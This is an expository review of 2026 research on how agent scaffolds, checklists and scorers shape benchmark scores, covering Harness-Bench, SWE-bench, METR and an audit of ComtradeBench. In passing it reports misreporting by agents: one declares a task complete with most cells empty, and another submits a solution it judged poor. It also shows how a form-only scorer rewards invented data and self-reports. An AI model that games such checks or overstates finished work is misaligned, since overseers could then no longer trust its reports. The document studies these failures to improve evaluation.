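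Letting a model think before it answers helps it follow some constraints but makes it worse at following others. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with constraints that a program can check. The only change between runs was whether thinking mode was on. Turning it on lowered the overall pass rate by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts changed from pass to fail or the reverse.

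Thinking raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for constraints that require planning across the whole response, such as counting or coordinating its parts. It lowered the rate by 8.5 points for constraints on exact form, where one stray word or punctuation mark means failure. Much of this loss was due to changes in answer length, since the loss was about 2 points among pairs of answers of similar length.

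Senthil Kumar chose the two groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the contrast may look clearer than it would on new data. However, four Hunyuan models showed the same pattern with the groups unchanged. For planning constraints, the relevance of the model's thinking to the constraint was almost unrelated to whether the final answer satisfied it. A reasoning trace that discusses a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model followed it.

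### When a checklist helps, does nothing or harms

A checklist can prevent an agent from stopping early if an item counts as complete only when something other than the agent's own statement confirms it. In one example from *StructAgent* (2026), an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 academic conferences and declared the task complete with only 8 filled in. A separate auditor re-read the spreadsheet and kept the task open until all 21 cells had a city. Blank cells are easy to detect reliably, but a check for blanks alone would miss a wrong city.

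A model can follow an instruction to check its work without solving more tasks. In Chen and colleagues' study of agent-written tests, GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of tasks with the standard prompt and in almost all tasks when told to write them. Its output grew by about 20%, but the number of tasks it solved stayed at 359. It may already have checked its patches in other ways, such as by running the project's existing tests. Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar result for instruction files, and neither study rules out a small benefit.

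Removing a check can save tokens but may lower the score. When instructed not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. The 95% interval for the change in the share of tasks solved runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so writing tests may have helped by several points or not at all.

On this evidence, a checklist is most likely to improve the result when its items direct the agent to check evidence outside its own reasoning and leave it enough steps to act on what it finds. A checklist probably doesn't improve correctness if the agent already makes the same checks or can satisfy an item by writing a sentence. It can make the result worse if it leads the agent to discard right answers, or if it adds rules about wording that a weaker model handles badly.

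Testing the model with and without the checklist can show which of these applies, if the test includes the tasks the model failed before and the prompt without the checklist has neutral text of the same length in its place.

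## Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

Plans, call minimums and checklists are parts of a scaffold, and most of the experiments so far changed one part at a time. Replacing the whole scaffold changes the prompt, the tools, the handling of long conversations and the stopping rule all at once. This can show how much a score depends on the scaffold, but not which part made the difference. Switching between the two PaperBench scaffolds reversed the order of o1 and Claude, but that experiment included only three models.

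### Seven scaffolds on the same tasks

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general tasks, mostly in business, research and software. Another 26 tasks involved images. In one general task, the agent must collect two documents from each of six people, keep the latest valid versions, fill in a register and remind only the people whose documents are missing.

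A program grades the files and records the agent leaves behind. Each task has three to seven modules, and the agent earns a module's points only if its work passes every check in that module. In the document task, the archive and register are together worth 40 points, the reminders 40 and complete delivery 20. An agent that tampers with protected files or breaks another safety rule scores zero on the whole task. Apart from these safety rules, the grader does not check how the agent worked, so a scaffold can change the score only by changing the result.

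The table gives average scores out of 100 for five of the models, and for all ten together.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Kimi-K3 | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 65.9 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 59.3 | 65.1 | 67.4 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 66.1 |
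| Hermes | 71.2 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 52.7 | 25.9 | 62.5 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 61.8 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 34.3 | 60.2 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models and 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. No scaffold was best for every model.

Some of the smaller gaps are probably due to chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.6 points lower in Nanobot than in OpenClaw (95% interval 3.0 to 10.2). If the other differences between scaffolds are about as uncertain, seven equally good scaffolds would show a gap of about 3.5 points between the highest and lowest scores by chance. A gap of 5 points is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on its scaffold, but Kimi-K3's gap of 9.5 points is harder to explain by chance.

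Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76), but this pattern disappears when only fully completed tasks count as successes. GLM-5.3 completed 22.3% of the tasks in Codex and 35.8% in OpenCode, although its average scores there differed by less than two points. A benchmark that gives partial credit can therefore make two scaffolds look equivalent even when the model completes many more tasks in one of them.

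### The interaction residual

Qwen's score in Goose could be low because Qwen is a weaker model, because Goose is a weaker scaffold, or because the two work badly together. The *interaction residual* isolates the last of these. It is

I(m, c) = S(m, c) − S(m, ·) − S(·, c) + S(·, ·),

where S(m, c) is the score of model m in scaffold c, S(m, ·) is the model's average over all scaffolds, S(·, c) is the scaffold's average over all models, and S(·, ·) is the overall average. It estimates d(m, c), the term for how well a model suits a scaffold in Hardy and colleagues' model.

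The overall average is 64.95. Qwen averages 52.77 across the seven scaffolds, which is 12.18 below it, and Goose averages 62.48 across the ten models, which is 2.47 below. If these two deficits simply added up, Qwen would score 64.95 − 12.18 − 2.47 = 50.30 in Goose. It scored 25.91, so

I = 25.91 − 52.77 − 62.48 + 64.95 = −24.39.

Qwen therefore did about 24 points worse in Goose than its own average and Goose's average would predict.

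The residual depends on which other models and scaffolds are in the table. Qwen's score lowers Goose's average, which makes Goose look worse than it is for the other nine models. They averaged 66.5 in Goose, slightly above their overall average of 66.3. When Yao and colleagues left Qwen out, the residual for GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose fell from +4.6 to +1.9. Qwen's two very low scores also lower its own average, so its residual in OpenCode is +9.9, although it scored only 2.7 points more there than in Codex.

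They also checked whether these pairings carry over to new tasks by picking scaffolds on some of the tasks and testing them on the rest. Picking a separate scaffold for each model, instead of one for all, raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the average score by at most 0.14 points. Using one good scaffold for all models already avoids very bad pairings like Qwen in Goose, and the remaining differences in average score between pairings seem to be mostly specific to the tasks or due to chance.

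### Why Qwen failed in Goose

OpenCode has a tool called read that opens text files. Goose has a read_image tool for images but none for text files, which a model can print with a shell command instead. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 Qwen runs in each scaffold. Qwen made 69 calls to nonexistent tools in Goose, 68 of them to read or read_file, and none in OpenCode. Other models in Goose read the files through the shell.

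The missing tool cannot directly explain the whole gap. The 69 calls occurred on 33 tasks, and losing every point on those tasks would account for only about 13 of the 39 points. Qwen more often made a related mistake, using the image reader on text files 273 times across 153 tasks.

Choosing the wrong tool did not sharply lower other models' scores. In annotated samples of 80 Goose runs per model, Qwen chose the wrong type of tool 35 times, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 28 times and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21 times. Yet the two DeepSeek models scored 66.0 and 65.9 in Goose, close to their averages across all scaffolds. Qwen also corrected 40 of the 41 tool errors in its sample, so getting stuck on an invalid call does not explain most of its failures.

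Qwen's runs in Goose stood out for how little they produced. Qwen scored at least 80 on 22.6% of the tasks and averaged only about 5 points on the rest. In OpenCode, it averaged about 30 on the tasks where it scored below 80. Its median run made 5 requests to the model in Goose and 15 in OpenCode.

For example, on a task to recover a set of calibration certificates, Qwen in Goose made two mistakes when it called the image reader, including giving an incomplete filename. It identified both in its reasoning but repeated them in its next calls. It eventually read the file and queried the database, but it never wrote the recovery plan, left six required files missing, and scored zero. In OpenCode it wrote the plan by its eighth request and scored 92. On another task in Goose, it worked out the main restrictions on a data release, then kept discussing details without writing anything. Yao and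 colleagues picked these cases from tasks that scored zero in Goose and at least 80 in OpenCode, so the cases illustrate the failure but don't show how common each version of it was.

The calls to read_file look more like a habit than a lack of ability. Qwen scored 58 to 65 in five other scaffolds, so it could read files and use them well. Training may create such habits, though nobody has shown that it did so in Qwen. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

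However, adapting to unfamiliar tools is itself an ability that research often requires. On one task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash also tried to call a file reader that wasn't available, received a list of the available tools and switched to the shell. A model that can't make that switch has a weakness, at least for anyone who wants to use it with new tools.

Neither explanation accounts for the runs that failed after Qwen had corrected its call. Qwen had the information by then, and its OpenCode runs showed that it could turn such information into finished files. Something else in Goose, such as its prompt or its handling of long replies, may have contributed. Rerunning Qwen in Goose with a tool called read_file added would separate these causes. If the score rose to about 60, the missing tool caused most of the loss, directly or indirectly. If the score barely moved, the cause lies elsewhere. Until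 someone runs this test, 25.9 is a poor estimate of what Qwen can do, although it is a fair score for Qwen in Goose.

Mistakes that persist in every scaffold are better evidence about the model. One Harness-Bench task required the agent to cite every policy clause that applied to an expense claim, including an exception for a missing receipt. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 cited the exception in all seven scaffolds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the main rulings right in all seven but cited the exception in only one.

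In other cases the scaffold is clearly at fault. Nanobot shortens long conversations by removing old material. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. In one of the runs, the model kept rereading small pieces of the source code and did not write its first change until its 46th request. A low score in that run would be weak evidence that the model could not have repaired the code if it had received the tool results.

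### Comparing a scaffold swap with a rerun

Because results vary between runs, some of the changes after a scaffold swap would have happened without it. In October 2026, Liu and Han measured this by running seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold with only a command line, and repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks each of four models solved. Where a cell has several numbers, each is the result of a separate run.

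| Scaffold | GLM-5.3-Flash | HY4-Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22, 19 | 23, 24 | 24, 23 | 36, 37, 36 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 20, 18 | 26, 24 | 21, 20 | 37 |
| OpenCode | 18, 18 | 21, 24 | 27, 27 | 38 |

Across all seven models, changing the scaffold reversed the result on 13% of the 45 tasks in the median comparison. Repeating the run in the same scaffold also reversed 13%, while changing the model reversed 26%.

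A larger set of 445 tasks allowed tighter estimates. Averaged over four models, pass rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. Claude Code sends the model the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent sends the least, so the extra instructions and tools made almost no difference to the average pass rate on these tasks. The effect on an individual model could still be as large as 5 points.

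Two model-scaffold pairings did show larger effects, in opposite directions. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but less than 2 points higher on the larger set. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks.

Liu and Han traced much of Qwen's loss to long replies. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 of Qwen's runs ended at this limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successful runs from 86 to 99 out of 146. This fits the explanation but could be chance (p = 0.076).

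OpenCode was the best scaffold for the same Qwen model in Harness-Bench. Yao and colleagues used different tasks, but they also set a different limit on reply length, allowing each model the maximum it supports. A single setting can therefore make a scaffold look well or badly suited to a model.

The repeated runs also show that a single run can suggest a scaffold effect that the combined runs do not support. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

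### Estimates from other benchmarks

Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark seem to have a clearer advantage. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks with nine models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have overtaken. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a specialised scaffold with a general one, using 12 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of the 12 on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of the 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. If the scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons independent, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 1 about 0.6% of the time. The comparisons share tasks and models, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than these percentages suggest.

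The best scaffold also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI's did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two points. That ninefold difference in cost reflects the models' prices and behaviour as well as the scaffolds.

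A similar reversal appears on GAIA, whose questions are closer to research than software repair is. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) fitted a regression with terms for the model, the scaffold and their interaction. In the main selection of the data, moving from the first scaffold to the third multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.6 for the reference model but by about 0.4 for Claude Haiku. In another selection, the reference model's gain almost disappeared.

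Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It doesn't report confidence intervals, but Miller's formula gives a standard error of about 2 points for a score near 70% on the benchmark's 500 problems, so differences of 11 and 15 points would be too large to come from sampling error alone. These are the largest differences Epoch AI saw, though, so a typical swap may matter much less, and newer models have since overtaken both of these.

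Epoch AI concluded in a review of the benchmark that performance depends as much on the scaffold as on the model's capabilities. Liu and Han's results don't support this for newer models on the same benchmark, since changing the model reversed twice as many results as changing the scaffold. Epoch AI also reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its set-up. The upgrade changed the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits together, so the new scaffold may account for only part of the rise.

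In the same month, METR found little difference in models' *time horizons* between its own scaffolds and the companies' products. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes about half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. For GPT-5, it compared Codex with Triframe, in which the model proposes several actions, rates them and carries out the best.

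To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors METR's scaffold but is not significant. These percentages don't measure the size of the difference, so they do not rule out a modest one. METR also warns that its versions of Claude Code and Codex were rough. Quadrupling the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon, so the original limit probably did not hold it back.

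Some of the failures METR observed came from using an interactive product without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work if the user wanted, although there was no user. Claude Code's prompt encourages to-do lists to keep long work organised. In one run, Opus 4.5 found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR suggests that the model may avoid reopening items it has already checked off. If so, the to-do list made the model less likely to revise its work.

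### Token use

Two scaffolds with similar scores can use very different amounts of computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, ICML 2026 workshop) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tasks solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
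| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

Differences in success rate between scaffolds ranged from 0 to 2 points with Qwen and from 0 to 8 points with MiniMax. The largest, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, had a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily miss a useful difference. It also gave all three scaffolds nearly the same system prompt, which may have made them behave more alike than they normally would.

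OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but much of this gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens, which Vats and Golev list as a possible cause. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens per turn, far fewer than it should take to resend the instructions and the whole conversation each time. Harness-Bench counted all the input and output sent through the models' interfaces, and there OpenCode used only about a third more tokens per task than Goose (331,000 versus 249,000).

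Liu and Han found cost differences smaller than fortyfold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was under 10%. A longer prompt did not always make a scaffold more expensive. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens overall because it sent the growing conversation back to the model at every step.

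This overhead does not affect the score if the agent has plenty of tokens. If a benchmark limits total tokens, an agent in a wasteful scaffold will run out earlier and may fail a task that the same model could have solved in a more efficient one.

### When the scaffold changes the question

A scaffold can also change how the model is told to answer. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information. Kapoor and colleagues found that their scaffold conflicted with this by instructing the agent to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Models sometimes explained why they could not answer, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

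*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a larger change. The study tested six models from early 2026, all since overtaken, on four safety benchmarks, three of which use multiple-choice questions. Across 60,112 graded answers, it compared asking the models questions directly with asking them through three scaffolds. The *map-reduce* scaffold splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate model call (a worker), and combines the results in a final call.

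Each worker received only its own part of the question, and the splitting step usually dropped the answer options. In a sample of 150 map-reduce runs, 75 of the original questions contained recognisable options, but at most five workers in any position received them. A worker might therefore write an open-ended explanation, and the final call, which still had the full question, would have to match it to option A, B or C.

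The map-reduce scaffold lowered the average score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. The other two scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a version with a critic, kept the question whole and each lowered the average by only 0.8 points.

Gringras then gave the options back to every worker and tested five of the models on 200 questions, half from TruthfulQA and half from BBQ, a test of social bias. The share of the loss recovered is

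(score with options restored − map-reduce score) / (direct score − map-reduce score).

For Claude Opus 4.6 this is (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 91%.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
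| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Losing the options probably explains most of the drop for Opus and a smaller part for GPT-5.2, although the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%. The restored version also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may have contributed to the recovery. Llama's drop must come from something else, such as dividing the reasoning between workers, or from chance.

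In two other tests, neither using several calls nor reasoning for longer reproduced the loss. When Gringras gave three workers the entire question and had a fourth call combine their answers, the models answered 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions acceptably, the same number as when they answered directly. Asking the models to reason at length in a single call changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered it by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

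The lower score is accurate for someone who plans to use this map-reduce scaffold, because they would get the worse answers. It is misleading as a measure of the models' knowledge, because the workers were answering a different question from the one in the benchmark. The final scores alone would not have revealed that the options were missing. Gringras found this by recording what the scaffold sent to the model in each call.

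## When the scaffold does the work and the scorer grades the form

A scaffold can make a task harder for the model by dropping part of the question, or much easier by doing the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. If the scorer also doesn't check whether the result is right, models of very different ability can get the same score.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported both faults in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Their paper, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, draws two distinctions. The first is *decision ownership*, which is whether the model or the scaffold makes a decision that success depends on. The second is between a *form scorer*, which checks the structure of a submission or the agent's report of its own work, and an *outcome scorer*, which checks the result against the correct answer or final state.

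### What the original scaffold did

In ComtradeBench, an agent collects records from a simulated data service modelled on public trade statistics. The service returns the records a page at a time. By design, it repeats some records, mixes in summary rows that don't belong in the data, and sometimes returns a temporary error instead of a page. The agent has three tools, for reading the task, fetching a page and submitting. It must submit a clean set of records, short metadata describing them and a log of what it did. A program generates the data from a numeric seed, so the evaluator always knows the correct records.

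The original scaffold did almost all of this for the model:

- It repeated requests that had failed, after a pause.
- It fetched page after page until there were none left.
- It removed duplicate records.
- It dropped the summary rows.
- It put together the final data and submitted it.

The model only filled in a template, for example by choosing which query to run.

*ComtradeBench*, the benchmark's release page, reports average scores over ten tasks. A script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100. Moonshot V1-128k, a Kimi model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 97.5, with identical scores on every task. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 97.2. The release page presents this result as a sign that a well-trained small model could solve the benchmark, but the script's score suggests that the scaffold was solving it.

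GPT-5 scored 93.2 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 89.3, so the leaderboard was not completely flat. Nearly all of Llama's shortfall from a perfect score came from a single run on one task, in which errors become more frequent as the agent makes progress. Llama first scored 18.7 on this task, then 97.5 and 94.5 in reruns. The same task accounts for about half of GPT-5's shortfall. GPT-5 lost about 24 points on it, about 15 of them for efficiency and a sparse log.

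### A scorer that never checks the records

The original scorer awards up to 30 points for correctness, 10 for the log, and 15 each for completeness, fault handling, efficiency and data quality. The release page describes correctness as having all the expected rows with the right values. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code instead compares the number of rows submitted with the number the agent itself declared. No part of the scorer checks the records against the true ones.

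To demonstrate this, they prepared three submissions for a task with 2,345 records, using the same log and the same form of metadata each time. They scored each one with the original scorer and with F₁, a standard measure of overlap with the correct answer:

F₁ = 2k / (s + g),

where k is the number of different correct records in the submission, s is the number of rows submitted and g is the number of true records. If there are 25 true records and an agent submits 20 of them plus 5 repeats, F₁ is 40/50, or 0.8.

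| Submission | Correctness (of 30) | Completeness (of 15) | Original score | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 18 | 15 | 0.648 | 0.000 |
| Invented records | 30 | 15 | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| Correct records | 30 | 15 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

An empty file received full marks for completeness, and invented records scored as well as correct ones. On a smaller task, a contradictory description lowered the score for correct records by 0.398, so an agent would score higher with invented data and a neat description than with correct data and a bad description.

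The marks for fault handling have the same weakness, because they depend on what appears in the log. On the two tasks that test recovery from errors, the scaffold repeated the failed requests automatically. A version of Moonshot V1 with a context window of about 8,000 tokens still scored 0 out of 15 for fault handling on both. Its notes about the retries had dropped out of the conversation before they could reach the log. The 128,000-token version scored 12 out of 15. According to the release page, these tasks test whether the agent's account is good enough to audit. Such an account is useful in practice, but it isn't evidence that the model can recover from an error.

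The form scorer also led to a finding that the data did not support. Zhang and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that errors do more harm when they intensify during a run than when they stay constant at the same average level. Under the original scorer, GPT-5 did 0.011 worse with intensifying errors (p = 0.034), which met their criterion for confirming the hypothesis. But its F₁ in the same runs was practically identical in the two conditions. Only one of the three models tested showed the effect, so it could also be due to chance.

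### Swapping the scaffold and the scorer

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether repairing one fault would be enough. Seven models did the duplicate-records task, which has 25 true records, with five seeds in each of two scaffolds, the original and a minimal version that left every decision to the model. They graded every run with both scorers.

| Scaffold | Model | Original scorer | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
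| Original | Each of the seven models | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Minimal | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Minimal | Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Minimal | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
| Minimal | GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Minimal | GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Minimal | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |
| Minimal | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Repairing only the scorer reveals nothing about the models. In the original scaffold, all seven submitted byte-identical, correct data on every seed, so every model gets a perfect F₁ score.

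With only the scaffold repaired, the scores separate the models but misstate the differences between them. Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5 by 0.180 even though both submitted perfect records every time, so the gap must come from something other than the data, such as the log or the number of requests. Llama receives more than half the marks without submitting any correct records. Without the scaffold, the original scorer still has some use, because it ranks the four perfect models above the other three. But a reader couldn't tell from its scores that GPT-5 had done the task perfectly and Llama had failed it completely.

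With both repairs, the score matches what each model achieved. The task is too easy to separate the top four models, and five runs are too few to estimate GPT-4o's success rate precisely. In a later set of 30 runs, GPT-4o succeeded 14 times.

### Conditions for measuring the model

Zhang and colleagues put the argument into two propositions. The non-identifiability proposition assumes that the scaffold makes every decision that matters and that the scorer checks only form and self-reports. Then any two models m₁ and m₂ that fill in the template equally well get the same score,

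S(m₁, c₀, j₀) = S(m₂, c₀, j₀),

and no analysis of the leaderboard can recover a difference between them. The experiment suggests that the assumption about the scaffold is enough to produce the tie, because the models also tied under F₁.

The identification proposition assumes that the model makes every decision that matters and that a better result always gets a higher score. Then, if

S(m₁, c, j) ≠ S(m₂, c, j)

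on the same seeds, the two models must have behaved differently. This is a claim about behaviour in those runs, and only repeated runs can show that the difference lasts.

From these propositions the researchers derive a condition that anyone can check before running a model:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model.

D_claimed is the set of decisions that the benchmark's designers claim to test, and D_model is the set that the scaffold leaves to the model. Every decision in D_claimed must also be in D_model. ComtradeBench's original scaffold left the model none of the five decisions listed above. Designers in this position can either return the decisions to the model or report the score as the whole system's performance.

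Leaving a decision to the model is necessary but may not be enough. The decision must also vary and affect the score. If A is the model's choice and Y is the score, this means that

Var(A) > 0 and E[Y | A = a₁] ≠ E[Y | A = a₂]

for at least two choices a₁ and a₂. If every model always chooses the same action, or if the choice makes no difference to the score, extra runs will not help.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an agent must need the intended ability to succeed on the test. An agent that finds a published solution online has made all its own decisions, but its score is no evidence that it could have solved the problem itself.

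### Three levels of decision ownership

Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of ownership.

| Level | Scaffold's part | Model's part |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | All the decisions that matter | Filling in a template |
| L1 | Fetching successive pages and writing the final file | Retrying or skipping a page after an error |
| L2 | Passing calls to the tools | Everything else, including re-entering the records and submitting them |

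L0 is the original scaffold. L1 was meant to isolate one relevant decision, but it failed the variance condition. Retrying carried no penalty, and the three models never skipped a page in 120 runs. Each retrieved an average of 83.2% of the true records, close to the maximum that a quirk of the simulated service allowed. When the researchers limited requests, the models skipped 38 times in 120 runs. However, a script that always retried lost even more than the models when errors intensified, so the limit itself caused most of the loss.

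At L2, eight models did five tasks with ten seeds each. Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

| Model | Original leaderboard (of 100) | Mean F₁ at L2 | Worst run at L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.974 | 0.824 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5 | 0.943 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5 | 93.2 | 0.930 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 0.924 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4o | – | 0.805 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.610 | 0.000 |
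| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The original leaderboard covers ten tasks instead of five, but that can't explain why Qwen went from near the top to zero.

The researchers also recommend reporting the worst run, because an average can hide occasional very low scores. GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 have almost the same mean, but GPT-5 scored zero once in 50 runs and Haiku never scored below 0.787. A single zero is weak evidence that GPT-5 is less reliable in general, and GPT-5 scored above 0.9 more often, in 72% of runs compared with Haiku's 60%.

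GPT-4o's failures on the duplicates task came mostly from how it handled a misleading error message. In all 30 of the later runs, it began by requesting page 0, although the numbering starts at 1. The service rejected the request with a message that included the flag "retry: true", which it also attaches to temporary errors. In 16 runs, GPT-4o repeated the identical request between four and nine times, as the flag suggested, then submitted an empty file and truthfully reported that it had no data. In the other 14, it tried page 1 after three or four rejections and went on to submit all 25 records with no duplicates. Recovering from a misleading error message is a useful skill, but a score of zero here doesn't mean that GPT-4o can't remove duplicates.

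### Failures in re-entering the data

Giving the model every decision at L2 introduced a new confound, because the model has to write out every record again in its submission call. Llama fetched records but submitted none of them, and Qwen never made a valid submission. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat these zero scores as failures to re-enter the data, not as evidence of bad decisions. Truncation doesn't explain the failures, because the five tasks have at most 60 records, which take about 3,200 tokens to write out, well within the 6,000-token limit.

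On a larger task, the output limit made success impossible for every model. The task has 750 records at about 54 tokens each, so a full submission would take about 40,500 tokens. Most models could write 6,000 tokens, enough for about 111 records. Even if all of them were correct, F₁ could not exceed

2 × 111 / (111 + 750) ≈ 0.26.

Models limited to 12,000 tokens could score at most 0.46. The best actual average was 0.127, and the researchers left this task out of the main results. As with Fan's long JSON template, a low score partly reflected how much the model had to write. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting models submit records in batches or only their identifiers, but have not tested either.

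Even the repaired benchmark tests only collecting and cleaning simulated records, which is useful in research but requires no judgment about evidence and no testing of ideas. The main comparison uses five small tasks, and the comparison of scaffolds and scorers uses one. The researchers were auditing their own benchmark. They had finished it before they suspected the faults, so they did not build it to prove their point, but a benchmark with both faults in such a pure form may be unusual.

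### The audit of τ-bench

To see whether the faults occur elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues audited the retail half of τ-bench, where an agent helps simulated customers cancel, change, return or exchange orders. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define the reward as

r = r_action × r_output.

Here r_action is 1 if the shop's final database matches the one correct final state, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise, each is 0. In one task, the agent must record the return of a water bottle, make no other change to the database, and tell the customer two amounts of money. The designers note that an agent can earn the full reward even if it skips a required step, such as asking the customer to confirm.

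The scorer passed the audit. It gave a saved successful run a score of 1. It gave the same run 0 after the researchers changed the content of one database entry but kept its format, and it also gave 0 to a run with a wrong answer in the right format.

An outcome scorer can still reward an agent for doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, because those tasks require no change and no particular answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

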